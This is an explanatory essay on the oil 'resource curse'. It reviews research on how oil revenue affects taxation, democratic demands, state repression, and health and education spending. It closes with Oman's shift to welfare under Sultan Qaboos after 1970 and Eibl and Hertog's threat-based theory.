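Ross tested the argument that untaxed people demand less say in government. He added to his equation the share of government revenue that came from taxes on goods, services, income, profits and capital gains. Countries that relied more on these taxes were more democratic, and the estimated effect of oil fell by 17 percent, so low taxes may explain about that much of the link between oil and autocracy. The tax effect disappeared when he allowed two or three years for it to work, and he inferred that people respond to a tax increase immediately or not at all. Government spending explained even less of the link, about 7 percent, but its effect lasted after three years.

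National figures can't settle whether taxation makes citizens more politically active, because governments that tax heavily also differ from those that don't in their courts, records and officials. A randomized tax campaign comes closer. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), the economist Jonathan Weigel studied the first citywide property-tax campaign in Kananga, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The provincial government sent collectors to neighborhoods that researchers had chosen at random from 356. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent. People in the taxed neighborhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or hand in an evaluation of the government, an increase of nearly a third.

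Almost nine in ten owners in the taxed neighborhoods still paid nothing, so the rise in participation can hardly have come only from those who paid. A collector's visit may have been enough to make people think the government had money and owed them something for it.

Laura Paler's experiment in Indonesia, *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), supports that reading. She ran an awareness campaign in one district that led some residents to see its budget as tax money and others to see it as a windfall. The tax group was more willing to monitor the budget and to act against incumbents. But when residents also learned how the government spent the money, the windfall group cared about misuse too. Brandon de la Cuesta, Helen Milner and colleagues found that people in Ghana and Uganda were about as willing to hold leaders to account for oil and aid money as for taxes (*Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal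 Demands for Accountability as Taxes in Ghana and Uganda*, 2019).

People in these countries did not think the oil money belonged to the ruler, but they often did not know how much there was or where it went. A tax bill partly provides that information. A ruler funded by oil may therefore gain as much from secrecy as from low taxes. Andersen and Ross note that many rulers have used national oil companies to hide transactions.

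These experiments measured modest acts over short periods, mostly in places where people could criticize officials without much danger. Attending a meeting called by the government is far safer than demonstrating in Riyadh. A tax could make Saudis angrier without making them more willing to demonstrate.

### New taxes and smaller subsidies

The Gulf monarchies have tried something close to the experiment on a national scale. Saudi Arabia cut state employees' allowances in 2016 and restored them the next spring. In January 2018 it introduced a 5 percent value-added tax and raised fuel prices. Within days the king ordered a monthly payment of 1,000 riyals, about 267 dollars, to state employees for a year. In July 2020, with oil prices low, the government tripled the tax to 15 percent. The rulers' concessions were financial, and Saudi citizens still have no elected national legislature.

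Kuwait, by contrast, had an elected parliament for most of the six decades up to 2024, though Kuwaitis paid no income tax in that time. Ross cites the political scientist Jill Crystal's finding that oil made Kuwait's rulers less accountable to the merchant families they had once relied on. That supports the tax argument for one small and wealthy group. But the later parliament and the Saudi tax show that paying taxes is neither necessary nor sufficient for citizens to get a voice.

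Jordan, which relied more on foreign aid than on oil, fits the theory better. Pressure for representation grew in the 1980s because aid fell and Jordanians abroad sent less money home, according to a study by Laurie Brand that Ross cites. Riots over price increases broke out in April 1989, and the king held parliamentary elections that November. He could no longer afford to respond to the anger with new payments, whereas the Saudi king could in 2018.

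The kind of benefit a ruler cuts may matter as much as the size of the cut. Gengler, Shockley and Ewers (2019), in *Refinancing the Rentier State*, asked Qataris to choose between competing subsidies and between competing kinds of state spending. Public goods mattered more to citizens' side of the bargain with the state than personal benefits, which go disproportionately to the elite and the ruling class. This supports the prediction of mass welfare, because it suggests that public goods do more than personal benefits to keep a population quiet.

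However, the elite who enjoy the favors may belong to the ruler's winning coalition, and they might plot against him if he cut their privileges. Cutting everyone's electricity subsidy could instead lead to protests. The experiments show which benefits Qataris would rather keep, but not what they would do if they lost them or whether they would ask for a vote in return.

### The uprisings of 2011 and 2019

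Revolutionary movements spread across the Middle East in 2011 and again in 2019, including in several countries whose governments had been spending oil money on their citizens for decades. Clarke (2025), in *The New Rentierism in the Middle East*, cites Bahrain, Libya, Algeria and Iraq as proof that oil-funded benefits had not made people passive. In Bahrain, protesters occupied a roundabout in the capital and demanded elections and a constitutional monarchy.

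Oil money may keep citizens quiet only if the state spends more than most oil states can afford. Clarke counts major revolutionary movements in ten countries, but none in Qatar, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, the monarchies with the most oil money to spend on each citizen. Vlaskamp puts Bahrain, Algeria and Iraq among the producers with modest oil income per person in the 1980s. Iraq also had an elected government in 2019, so its protests are weak evidence about autocrats.

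Libya doesn't fit that explanation, because it had far more oil per person than Algeria or Iraq and still had a revolution. Some of the richest monarchies also had protests. Kuwait's prime minister resigned in November 2011 after protesters broke into the parliament building, and Saudi Arabia had smaller protests that year, when its king also announced enormous new handouts. Those handouts suggest that the Saudi government did not think its earlier spending had bought enough loyalty.

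Oil money also left protesters little chance of winning once they were in the streets. Pinckney (2020), in *Curving the Resource Curse*, expects oil and gas wealth to weaken three things that help a nonviolent movement succeed: mass participation, divisions within the elite, and defections by soldiers. In Bahrain, forces from neighboring countries did more to save the monarchy than decades of spending on its own citizens. The government's first crackdowns failed to clear the roundabout, so it called in its neighbors, and according to Clarke about 1,000 Saudi military personnel and 500 Emirati police arrived. Bahraini forces cleared the protesters over the following days.

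## Oil revenue and state violence

Oil-funded rulers can stay in power for decades by killing opponents or by paying them off, so researchers can't judge how violent a ruler is from the length of the reign. They instead compare oil income with records of physical integrity rights, meaning protection from killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment by the state. Most find more abuse in oil states, but the gap depends on how they measure oil, and some of the richest producers kill few of their citizens.

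### The main cross-country comparison

DeMeritt and Young (2013), in *A political economy of human rights*, compared 141 states from 1977 to 1999. They expected more abuse in oil states because governments there lose little tax revenue by repressing people.

DeMeritt and Young took their measure of abuse from CIRI, a database whose coders read the annual human rights reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International and scored each of the four abuses from 0 to 2. They added the scores and reversed the scale, so that 0 means no recorded abuse and 8 means frequent use of all four. They measured oil both by whether fuel brought in more than a third of a country's export revenue and by oil and gas rents per person. They adjusted for democracy, income, population, war, violent dissent, the leader's job security, mountainous terrain and the country's earlier abuse.

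The table adds up their estimates for low and high scores, in percentage points.

| Abuse score | Oil exporter compared with non-exporter | Highest rents per person compared with lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | −11.7 | −34.6 |
| 3 | no clear change | no clear change |
| 4 | +6.2 | no clear change |
| 5 to 8 | +4.3 | +40.8 |

An oil exporter was thus about 10 percentage points more likely to score 4 or higher. Almost all of that increase was in the middle of the scale, and the chance of the worst score rose by only 0.1 percentage points. DeMeritt and Young suggest that rulers hold back because severe abuse provokes revolt later, and oil doesn't remove that danger.

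The first column is a more realistic guide than the second, more alarming one. The second column describes a country with average population, average income and rents near the maximum. No such country exists, and only a few small states, such as Kuwait and Qatar, have had rents that high.

The result for exporters was also more robust. When DeMeritt and Young controlled for the high level of repression in the Middle East and North Africa, exporters still had significantly more abuse on all three indexes (CIRI and two others), while higher rents per person were linked to significantly more abuse on only one. Exporters had more of all four abuses, whereas higher rents per person were linked only to more killing and torture. Violence therefore seems to be linked more to depending on oil than to having a lot of it, and war or bad government can itself make a country dependent on oil.

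Like Ross's first study of democracy, this one mostly compares countries with one another and holds income constant, and both choices can distort the estimate. It also holds democracy constant, which may hide some of the harm, because the estimate then leaves out any abuse that oil causes by keeping autocrats in office. Most importantly, DeMeritt and Young did not measure taxes in this test, so their result would look the same if oil states were more violent simply because they could afford more police.

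### Three reasons to expect violence

Researchers often combine separate explanations for the link between oil revenue and state violence. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, a working paper from the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, gives two in one sentence when it says that oil gives leaders an incentive to stay in office and the resources to stifle dissent. The funding claim, which is Ross's repression effect, is that rents pay for police and prisons. The lost-tax claim is that rents make repression cheaper because the ruler loses less tax revenue. The prize claim, as in Bove and colleagues' model, is that rents make office more valuable, so rulers will use more violence to keep it.

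A country might find oil in year 1, start selling it in year 5 and abolish income tax in year 10. If violence rose in year 1, the prize claim would fit best, because the ruler would have future wealth to protect but no new money, and would still need his taxpayers. A rise in year 5 would best fit the funding claim, and a rise in year 10 would best fit the lost-tax claim. These changes are rarely so far apart in real countries, but some studies come close to separating their effects.

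Carey, Bell and colleagues (2022), in *Oil discoveries, civil war, and preventive state repression*, found that repression rose between the discovery of new reserves and the government's access to them. They argue that potential rebels have a reason to fight before the government becomes richer and harder to beat, and that the government represses the population to prevent this. Neither new revenue nor lost interest in taxpayers explains this well. The prize claim explains it better, although in this account people rebel because they fear a stronger government as well as because they want the oil. A government might also use force at this stage to clear land for drilling.

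### Taxes, loans and unpaid soldiers

Cingranelli, Fajardo-Heyward and Filippov (2014), in *Principals, Agents and Human Rights*, found that governments with more revenue, whatever its source, tended to protect rights better, as did governments that relied more on taxes. This counts against money for police being the main cause of abuse, since governments with more money would then be more abusive. The three researchers argue that dependence on taxpayers makes politicians want to prevent abuse, while larger budgets let politicians pay officials properly and hold them to account. According to FORRT's database of repeated studies, another team reproduced a key estimate from the original data in 2022, which confirms the calculation but does not show that the explanation is right.

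Oil would then weaken politicians' motive to protect people from abuse, but it would also reduce abuse by paying for a police force that obeys orders. Kuwait collects little tax and has a great deal of revenue per person, so it gets much of the benefit along with the harm. A poor country where oil replaces taxes without adding much to the budget gets mainly the harm.

Government borrowing allows a sharper comparison, because a government that borrows still needs taxpayers to repay the loan. Clay and DiGiuseppe (2017), in *The Physical Consequences of Fiscal Flexibility*, studied 157 states from 1982 to 2009 and found less abuse where investors considered the government a safe borrower. Within a given country, a credit rating 20 points higher out of 100 was followed the next year by an improvement of about a third of a point on CIRI's scale. Investors may favor governments that were already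 becoming better run, though the estimate controls for growth, war and democracy.

Part of the explanation is that governments that can't borrow can still afford to send existing police to beat protesters, whereas meeting the protesters' demands takes money that the ruler's supporters may already be receiving. The other part is violence that no ruler ordered. In the early 1990s, Mobutu's government in Zaire paid its soldiers in banknotes that shopkeepers refused to accept, and the soldiers used their weapons to take what they needed. Clay and DiGiuseppe also describe Uruguay, where prison beatings became routine after the country's credit rating fell in 2002 and its prison budgets ran short.

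These findings count against the simplest form of the funding claim, since governments can just as well use extra money to restrain soldiers. They fit the lost-tax claim better. Oil and loans both provide cash, but only oil frees the government from relying on taxpayers, and only oil is associated with more abuse. Still, none of these studies shows a ruler deciding to kill people because he no longer needed their taxes.

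Voters can restrain a government that doesn't depend on taxes. Conrad and DeMeritt (2013), in *Constrained by the bank and the ballot*, examined 146 countries from 1981 to 2011 and found that unearned revenue was associated with more abuse, but that democratic institutions weakened the link. An autocrat with oil money may need neither people's votes nor their taxes, but an elected president still needs their votes. DeMeritt and Young note that some studies link foreign aid to more repression and others to less, perhaps because a donor can cut off aid, while oil revenue doesn't depend on a donor.

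### Newspapers and the value of office

A ruler can keep his opponents uninformed before he resorts to killing or torturing them. *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), by Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, examines why any dictator tolerates a free newspaper. In the model, the newspaper reports which officials are incompetent or corrupt, which helps the dictator, but it also informs the public, who may revolt. A dictator without oil accepts this risk because his income depends on a working economy, which needs capable officials. A dictator with oil needs those officials less and has more to lose in a revolt, so he is more likely to close the newspaper.

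Their data supported this. Even after they allowed for lasting differences between countries, the press was less free in oil-rich countries, especially non-democracies. The theory combines the prize claim with one similar to the lost-tax claim, that a dictator cares less about having good officials when he doesn't live off what the economy produces.

Censorship also makes state violence harder to measure. The CIRI data include only abuses that reach Amnesty International or the State Department, and fewer reports get out of a country with no independent journalists. If oil-rich dictators censor more, the data probably understate how much they kill and torture.

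### Buyers and investors

A ruler who doesn't need his citizens' taxes may still need foreign companies to drill for oil and foreign customers to buy it. In a master's thesis, *The Moderating Effects of the Need for Multinational Investment on State Repression*, Saroka (2020) used maps of resource sites and state violence to test whether needing foreign companies restrains governments. Saroka predicted more violence near the sites, but less where the government needed multinational companies to extract the resource, and the results supported this. Zimbabwe used its own state firms to exploit the Marange diamond fields after their discovery in 2006. It sent in the police that year and the army in 2008. The soldiers forced civilians to dig, which shows that a government can still mistreat people whose labor it needs.

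Who buys the oil also seems to matter. Bader and Daxecker (2015), in *A Chinese Resource Curse?*, compared oil suppliers from 1992 to 2010. Those that depended on sales to the United States had worse human rights records than those that depended on sales to China, the opposite of what critics of China usually expect. They point out that the United States formed its ties with suppliers decades earlier, before human rights became part of its foreign policy, while China arrived in the 1990s and often had to offer generous loans.

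The gap came from long-term differences, not year-to-year changes, in how much oil each supplier sold to either country, so it is weak evidence that American purchases caused the abuse. The United States may have bought from governments that were already repressive, or ignored repression by governments whose oil it wanted.

### What the security money buys

Wright, Frantz and Geddes found that dictatorships spent more on their militaries when their oil income rose. This fits the funding claim, though they suggest that the spending helped to deter coups. In an average year, about 2.4 percent of the autocracies in their data gave way to another autocracy and 2.2 percent became democratic. Oil income made replacement by another autocracy less likely, but this effect was somewhat smaller and less certain when they left out the Middle East and North Africa.

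Good Authority's *How oil helps dictatorships survive*, a plain-language account of the study, explains that oil protects dictators by making it easier for them to buy the military's support. This differs from buying equipment to put down protests, but a defense budget does not distinguish the two, and money that enriches generals may not appear in it at all. Angola once spent 6 billion dollars a year on its military, or 5.2 percent of GDP, yet bought few major weapons. A post on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, asks whether much of the money was used to enrich favored groups.

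Military spending is therefore a poor measure of violence against the public. It can even make a ruler less violent, if officers who feel secure give him less reason to purge them. But oil also makes a coup more rewarding, so the income that pays for officers' loyalty also raises its price. The protective effect still appears in the data, which suggests that rulers have usually been able to pay, but the data don't show whether they spent the money on salaries, on contracts or on several forces that watched one another.

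### When crowds come out

*Buying Quiescence*, a study of 153 autocratic countries from 1971 to 2016, found no link between reliance on resource rents and mass mobilization for democracy. People under oil-funded autocrats seem to demand democracy about as often as people under other autocrats.

Protesters in oil-rich autocracies may be less likely to continue once the government uses force. Girod, Stewart and Walters (2018), in *Mass protests and the resource curse*, compared what happened after autocrats used force against mass campaigns from 1945 to 2006. Repression tended to end the protests in oil-rich autocracies, but was more likely to bring out larger crowds in oil-poor ones, as it did in Egypt and Tunisia in 2011. They argue that a ruler with oil can withstand domestic and foreign criticism and keep repressing, and that protesters who realize this give up. Pinckney cites a 2019 study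 by Kirisci and Demirhan, which similarly found that nonviolent campaigns failed more often as oil revenue rose.

This suggests that oil may also lead to violence by making repression more likely to work, which none of the three claims covers. A ruler who expects a massacre to keep protesters at home may have less reason to negotiate than one who expects it to double the size of the next demonstration, even if he values his office no more highly and would lose just as much tax.

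The uprisings of 2011 fit the link between oil and violence poorly, although they are often used to illustrate it. DeMeritt and Young contrast Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi's government had oil and fought its people, with Egypt and Tunisia, which relied much less on oil and where repression was milder. But Syria's government earned far less from oil than Libya's and killed many more people. Gaddafi's repression also failed. An armed rebellion and a NATO air campaign followed, and he was dead by October.

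### Rich monarchies that kill few citizens

Kuwait, Qatar, Oman and the United Arab Emirates kill few of their own citizens, although they tax them little and have more money for police than almost any other governments. If more police funding and less reliance on taxes were enough to make a state violent, these four would be among the most violent in the world. They are the clearest evidence that rents make state violence possible but not inevitable.

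DeMeritt and Young acknowledge such exceptions and suggest that population explains them. Saudi Arabia, with about 27 million people, could afford to share its oil money, while China, with about 1.3 billion, could not pay off its protesters and used force against them in 1989. But Saudi Arabia was not much smaller than the average country, which had about 34 million people. Oil income per person is a more plausible explanation, and it would also help explain why their results for rents per person were less robust than those for exporters.

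The index may also understate abuses in these monarchies. CIRI's coders treat 50 or more cases of an abuse in a year as frequent, whatever the country's population, and Qatar has only a few hundred thousand citizens. The index's measure of extrajudicial killing excludes executions ordered by a court. Saudi Arabia executed 81 men in one day in March 2022 and more than 340 people in 2025, many of them foreigners convicted of drug offenses.

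Gulf rulers also have ways to control people without killing them. The United Arab Emirates convicted 69 people in one mass trial in 2013, many of them members of an Islamist group that had called for political reform. Resonans' *How Democracy Slips on Oil* cites the historian Toby Craig Jones, who points to the state's control of water and desalination. People in a desert country who depend on the government for drinking water are in a weak position to fight it.

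Few killings may also mean that few people have challenged the ruler. Armed militants seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca in November 1979. Saudi forces took two weeks to retake it, and in January 1980 the government beheaded 63 of the men it had captured, most of them Saudis.

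## Health and schooling in states that live on oil

Rulers can also let people die through neglect. Researchers look for neglect in vaccination rates, child deaths, school enrollment and literacy. Most studies find that oil countries do worse than other countries with the same income, while a smaller group finds that oil improves health and schooling. Both findings could be right, since a country can be healthier than it would have been without oil and still less healthy than equally rich countries.

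### Oil countries and others with the same income

*How to Use Oil Revenues Efficiently* (Devarajan, 2018) compared countries' oil rents from 1995 to 2005 with their health and literacy over the following ten years, holding income per person and openness to trade constant. The table uses its estimates to show how much a country whose oil rents equal 20 percent of GDP differs from a country without oil.

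| Outcome | Gap at the same income | Gap at the same income and government spending |
|---|---|---|
| Children vaccinated against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | −7.8 points | −8.4 points |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births | +14.8 | +16.0 |
| Adult literacy | −3.2 points | −3.4 points |

The gaps hardly change when Devarajan also holds government spending on health or education constant, so smaller budgets don't explain them. Oil countries seem to get less for the money they spend. The literacy result is the weakest of the three and is not statistically significant in one of his four versions.

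In *The resource curse and child mortality, 1961–2011*, Wigley (2017) followed 167 countries and found that those with little petroleum did better at reducing deaths among children under five. He argues that governments in these countries have more reason to keep children healthy because of the kind of revenue they depend on. Eibl and Hertog report that Thorvaldur Gylfason's 2001 study linked natural resources to lower public spending on education and lower secondary enrollment.

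### Studies that find benefits

Eibl and Hertog object that most of these studies, like Ross's on democracy, hold current income constant. They cite two that control only for conditions before the resource wealth and find that it improves human development, Cotet and Tsui's *Oil, Growth, and Health* (2013) and Pineda and Rodriguez's *Curse or Blessing?* (2010). *Curse or Blessing?* uses the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, health and education. It finds that countries with more natural resources made larger gains on the index between 1970 and 2005, mainly in health and education. The benefit was much smaller in Latin America.

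The treatment of income probably explains only part of the disagreement. Suppose a country discovers oil and its GDP rises from 8 billion dollars to 10 billion, with oil rents making up 20 percent of the new total. In Devarajan's estimates, the higher income would prevent about 3 child deaths per 1,000 births, but the oil rents would be associated with about 15 more, for a net increase of 11 or 12. Income would have to rise to more than two and a half times its old level to cancel the apparent harm.

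The way researchers measure oil may matter more. As in the studies of democracy, war or bad government can raise oil's share of GDP and also kill children. Pineda and Rodriguez instead measured how abundant a country's resources were. But Wigley, who also studied improvement over time, reached the opposite conclusion about children's health, so the choice of countries, years and controls must matter too.

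Oil countries seem to have worse health than their income would suggest, as we would expect if their rulers neglected their people. But if rulers did neglect them, more oil money should also do little to improve health, and that looks wrong if Pineda and Rodriguez are right.

### What governments spend

Studies of government budgets also disagree. *Does oil hinder social spending?* (Hong 2017) examined dictatorships from 1972 to 2008 and, according to Eibl and Hertog, found that oil reduced spending on health and education. *Oil Bonanza and the Composition of Government Expenditure* (Okada and Samreth 2019) covered the same years but included democracies, for a total of 148 countries. It studied what happened after a country discovered a giant oilfield, one with at least 500 million barrels of recoverable oil. Governments can decide to look for oil, but finding a giant field in a particular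 year is largely luck, so the discovery is unlikely to result from good or bad government.

Total government spending rose several years after an oil discovery. Defense spending rose too, while spending on health, education and social protection showed no clear change on average. But the effect depended on how democratic a country was. On a scale from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic), recent discoveries raised health spending in countries below about −2 and lowered it in countries above that. Education spending followed a similar pattern. Okada and Samreth suggest that autocrats spend on health to appease the public, while democracies already spend a good deal on it.

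Endrikat (2017) found that autocracies dependent on natural resources spent less on education, which counts against the prediction of mass welfare. He also found slight evidence that they spent more on social protection, such as pensions and benefits. A ruler might prefer this mix because pensions can buy loyalty without giving people the skills to organize, as education can.

Okada and Samreth measured each kind of spending as a share of GDP, which can hide increases in the amount spent. If oil raises a country's GDP from 10 billion dollars to 15 billion and health spending stays at 3 percent, the health budget grows from 300 million dollars to 450 million. Even if the share fell to 2.5 percent, the budget would grow to 375 million. A finding of "no effect" on the share can therefore mean that the government budgeted much more money for clinics, though they may not have received all of it.

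### From budgets to working clinics

Devarajan cites a survey which found that 90 percent of Chad's non-wage health spending never reached its intended use. Classrooms in Chad cost four times as much to build as those in the next most expensive African country. Cameroon spent 50 dollars per person on health but had the disease pattern of countries that spend 10 dollars. Devarajan acknowledges that years of conflict explain some of the waste in Central Africa.

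Health spending can also go to clinics that most people never use. *Extending the concept of the resource curse* (Cockx and Francken, 2014) describes how the rich in Angola had heavily subsidized private health care while the rural poor lacked even the most basic treatment. A budget would record money for either kind of care as health spending, but in selectorate theory the subsidized private care is a private good for people close to power.

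The Gulf monarchies have done far better. Their citizens spend many years in school and live long lives. But teachers in many of these countries are often absent, and students in Qatar do much worse on standardized tests than students in Vietnam, a far poorer country. *Natural resource wealth and public social spending in the Middle East* (Francken and Cockx, 2015) cites earlier research that found that education spending was high across the region, but several countries without much oil got better results.

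A ruler who builds schools to provide jobs gets much of what he wants as soon as he hires the teachers, whether or not the pupils learn. In Kuwait, wages, subsidies and transfers took up about 88 percent of central government spending between 1990 and 2015. Buildings can serve a similar purpose. Devarajan cites a theory by James Robinson and Ragnar Torvik in which politicians choose projects that cost more than they are worth because the political benefits are large. A new hospital gives a contractor business and the ruler an opening ceremony even if it never has enough nurses. Overall, though, Devarajan finds that oil governments tend to spend too little on investment and too much on running costs.

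Devarajan blames the waste on a lack of public scrutiny of oil money. His evidence for this explanation is weaker than his evidence for the waste. Countries where people have more say in government enroll more students in secondary school. But when he compares each country with its own past and holds corruption constant, the link is no longer statistically significant.

### Oil money in Brazilian towns

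Comparing towns in one country avoids many of these problems, because the towns share a constitution, a currency and a national government. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels did this with oil-producing municipalities in Brazil. According to Okada and Samreth's summary of the study, oil money raised the towns' revenue and their spending on public goods and services, but not necessarily household income. Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues report in *The Political Resource Curse* (2012) that the services improved little or not at all. Caselli and Michaels also found indirect evidence that officials had diverted some of the money.

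Brollo and colleagues looked for a reason in local politics. They studied federal transfers rather than oil money because the transfers jump when a town's population passes certain thresholds. Towns just above and just below a threshold are otherwise much alike, so differences between them probably result from the money. The central government also audited the accounts of randomly chosen towns, which gave the researchers a measure of corruption that didn't depend on local reports.

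A 10 percent increase in transfers raised the incidence of corruption, broadly defined, by 4.7 percentage points and of severe violations by 7.3 points. The share of the mayor's opponents with a college degree fell by 2.7 points. The mayor's chance of reelection still rose by 4 points.

Their model explains how theft and reelection can rise together. The services that voters receive are

competence × (budget − amount stolen)

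Voters see the services but not the theft, so they can't tell whether a clinic is bad because the mayor is dishonest or because the mayor is incompetent. If a mayor steals $1 million from a $10 million budget, services fall by 10 percent and the mayor looks much less able. With a $20 million budget, the same theft reduces services by only 5 percent. A mayor with a larger budget can therefore steal more before voters lose confidence.

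The opportunity to steal also changes who runs for office. The model assumes that capable people have better careers to lose if auditors catch them, so a larger budget mainly attracts less capable candidates. A mayor who faces weaker opponents can steal even more. The data support this account, since voters punished exposed corruption less in towns just above the thresholds, where transfers were larger. Larger transfers did not seem to help mayors raise campaign money, which could have been another explanation for their reelection.

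Residents can benefit from outside money even when it increases corruption. Stephan Litschig studied the same kind of transfers as Brollo and colleagues, but in the 1980s, and found that they increased spending on schools and improved literacy. Both studies could be correct. For example, a mayor who receives an extra million dollars might steal 400,000 and spend the rest on teachers. In that case, outside money would not always have results as disappointing as those Caselli and Michaels found.

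Brazilian mayors also have to win elections, so they are an imperfect guide to autocrats. Local officials in China are a closer comparison because they don't depend on competitive elections. Devarajan cites a 2014 study by Hong that found that resource-rich Chinese cities had fewer services, including education, transport and housing construction, than other cities. But unlike a national ruler with oil, who has neither voters nor superiors to fear, these officials answer to superiors in the Communist Party who can dismiss them.

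### Differences among oil states

On average, oil states probably provide less health care and schooling than they could afford, though their people may still be better off than they would have been without oil. The average is a poor guide to any particular ruler, partly because some have far more money per person than others. According to calculations cited by Devarajan, ending extreme poverty through equal cash payments to everyone would take 6 percent of resource revenue in Angola and Gabon, but about a third in Chad and South Sudan.

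Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had slightly more than 8,000 dollars of resource rents per person between 1995 and 2014, so income per person can't explain why children died at a much higher rate in Equatorial Guinea. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Both rates fell by about 150, but Equatorial Guinea's went from less than twice Oman's to 12 times as high.

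By 2010 Oman's rate was 23 deaths per 1,000 births below the Middle East average, and Equatorial Guinea's was 20 above the average for sub-Saharan Africa. A study that averaged these two differences would find almost no average effect. But the two countries' rates were 100 deaths per 1,000 births apart, more than six times the difference that Devarajan's estimates imply between a country with oil rents of 20 percent of GDP and one with none. Eibl and Hertog attribute the contrast to the kind of threat each ruler faced.

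## Why some oil-rich rulers share the money

Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource rents per person, but children died at a far higher rate in Equatorial Guinea. The table shows deaths before age five per 1,000 births, from UNICEF's *Oman* and *Equatorial Guinea*.

| Year | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 39 | 177 |
| 1995 | 24 | 170 |
| 2010 | 12 | 109 |
| 2024 | 10 | 68 |

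In 2010 the child mortality rate in Equatorial Guinea was about nine times Oman's. Eibl and Hertog's figures show a twelvefold gap, but they seem to mix two measures. Their figure of 9 for Oman is close to the 9.5 that FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for Oman* gives for deaths in the first year of life, while their figure for Equatorial Guinea matches the rate for all children under five.

Oman also had a head start, because it began exporting oil in 1967, while Equatorial Guinea became a large producer only in the mid-1990s. But Oman progressed faster once it had oil. Its infant mortality fell by 62 percent in its first 15 years as an exporter, while under-five mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell by 36 percent between 1995 and 2010.

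### A sultan who feared schools

Sultan Said bin Taimur took over a nearly bankrupt Oman in 1932 and spent most of his reign paying off his father's debts. Oil helped raise the state's yearly revenue about fortyfold between 1960 and 1970, but he stayed just as frugal. His 1968 budget gave 75 percent of spending to defense, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. In 1970 the country had no secondary schools and only three primary schools, with about 900 pupils, all boys.

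Said thought educated people were dangerous. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. *'Without Sultan Qaboos, We Would Be Yemen'* (Phillips and Hunt, 2017) quotes his prediction that a young Omani who went abroad to university would "finish in Moscow" and come home to make trouble. He therefore acted almost exactly as rulers do in the formal models, withholding education because it was a public good that might help people organize against him.

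A leftist and nationalist revolt began anyway in 1965 in Dhofar, in the south. The rebels complained mainly that Oman remained poor while its oil income grew and people in neighboring countries lived better. In 1968 the movement became openly Marxist and set out to overthrow the rulers throughout Oman and the other Gulf sheikhdoms. A second group formed in 1969 to recruit discontented young people across Oman, and in 1970 it attacked the army in the north.

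Britain had run much of Said's government and was preparing to withdraw from the Gulf. Its diplomats had urged him for years to build hospitals and schools, and they now doubted that he would survive beyond 1971. In July 1970 British officers and intelligence staff replaced him with his son Qaboos. According to Phillips and Hunt, Qaboos had never been to the capital, and Said was the only Omani who fired a shot during the coup.

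### Schools and soldiers after 1970

Qaboos ordered schools, clinics and water supplies within days. The number of pupils rose to 10,000 by the end of the year. By 1973 Oman had 68 schools, and the number of clinics had risen from 13 to 29. Government spending rose from 20.6 million rials to 46 million in 1971, and by another 70 percent in 1972. Development projects, including schools and hospitals, made up more than 40 percent of spending in 1972.

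He paid for this while also increasing military spending. In 1975 he spent more than 500 million rials, 45 percent of it on defense and security. That share was much smaller than his father's 75 percent, but it came to at least 225 million rials, about 11 times the state's entire spending at the time of the coup. The remaining 55 percent was also far more than any earlier Omani government's total budget.

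Rebels who changed sides got generous terms, including cash for their weapons. Those who kept fighting faced a brutal campaign, in which British-led forces burned villages, shot livestock and displayed the bodies of dead fighters in a market. Iran sent military help from late 1972. The government had won by 1976, but because it also used payments and force and had Iran's help, we can't tell from its victory how much the clinics contributed. However, a British dispatch in 1970 already reported that civilian government was winning Dhofaris back.

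Phillips and Hunt show that some of these changes began under Said. Omanis commonly credit Qaboos alone, a story his British advisers began to promote within days of the coup. But by December 1969 Said's government had completed a water supply for Muscat and was building two hospitals and a girls' school. Infant mortality was already falling by about 4 percent a year in the 1960s, and the decline sped up to about 6 percent a year in the 1970s and 10 percent in the 1980s. The figures for the years before 1970 are rough because Oman kept few records then.

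Qaboos was also lucky. Oil revenue nearly quadrupled after the 1973 oil crisis. In 1974 the state bought a majority stake in the national oil company, which eventually raised the state's share of the profits from about half to about 90 percent. Qaboos could also recruit Omanis whose families had lived in Zanzibar, often for generations, until the 1964 revolution drove them out. Between 8,000 and 10,000 of them had moved to Oman by 1975. Many had gone to British-style schools, and they filled posts in the planning council, the central bank, the ports and the health service.

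This luck explains how Oman could afford to build so much, but it is less helpful in explaining why its ruler chose to. The number of pupils had jumped and spending had begun to rise before the 1973 windfall. Said had taken in some of the Zanzibar refugees, but he refused to let Omanis who had studied abroad come home. His son invited those Omanis to return.

### Which threats lead to welfare

This case is the basis for Eibl and Hertog's theory that oil rulers share the money when they are threatened. The theory is about center-seeking threats, meaning organized mass movements that want to take over the national government, because welfare can win over such a movement's potential supporters.

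Other kinds of opposition should do less to make a ruler share the money. He can buy off a rival prince or general with a private payment. Riots may fade before he can build schools in response. Separatists want to govern themselves, which better clinics run from the capital don't let them do. Governments therefore usually treat separatism as a military problem, and sometimes punish the region by withdrawing services.

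The theory allows for rulers who misjudge the danger. Said and Qaboos had the same oil and faced the same rebels, but only Qaboos responded with welfare. Policy in Oman changed because the threat led other powerful people to replace Said with Qaboos, which would not have happened if Said had been harder to remove.

### The test across countries

To see whether the pattern holds elsewhere, Eibl and Hertog used the Varieties of Democracy database, in which experts rate, on a scale from 0 to 4, the movements that seek to change a country's political system. They counted a country as threatened once its rating reached 3, which means the movement posed a substantial threat to the government. They classed leftist, rightist and religious movements as center-seeking, and put separatist and autonomist movements in another group. They counted a country as oil-rich if it consistently received at least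 500 dollars of oil rents per person.

The synthetic control method estimates what would have happened in a threatened country without the threat. It combines data from unthreatened countries into a synthetic version of the country that follows the real one's path before the threat. For example, secondary enrollment in both versions might rise from 10 to 20 percent in the decade before a revolt. If enrollment then reaches 50 percent in the real country and 35 percent in the synthetic one, the estimated effect of the threat is 15 percentage points.

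Eibl and Hertog followed each country for 15 years after the threat began.

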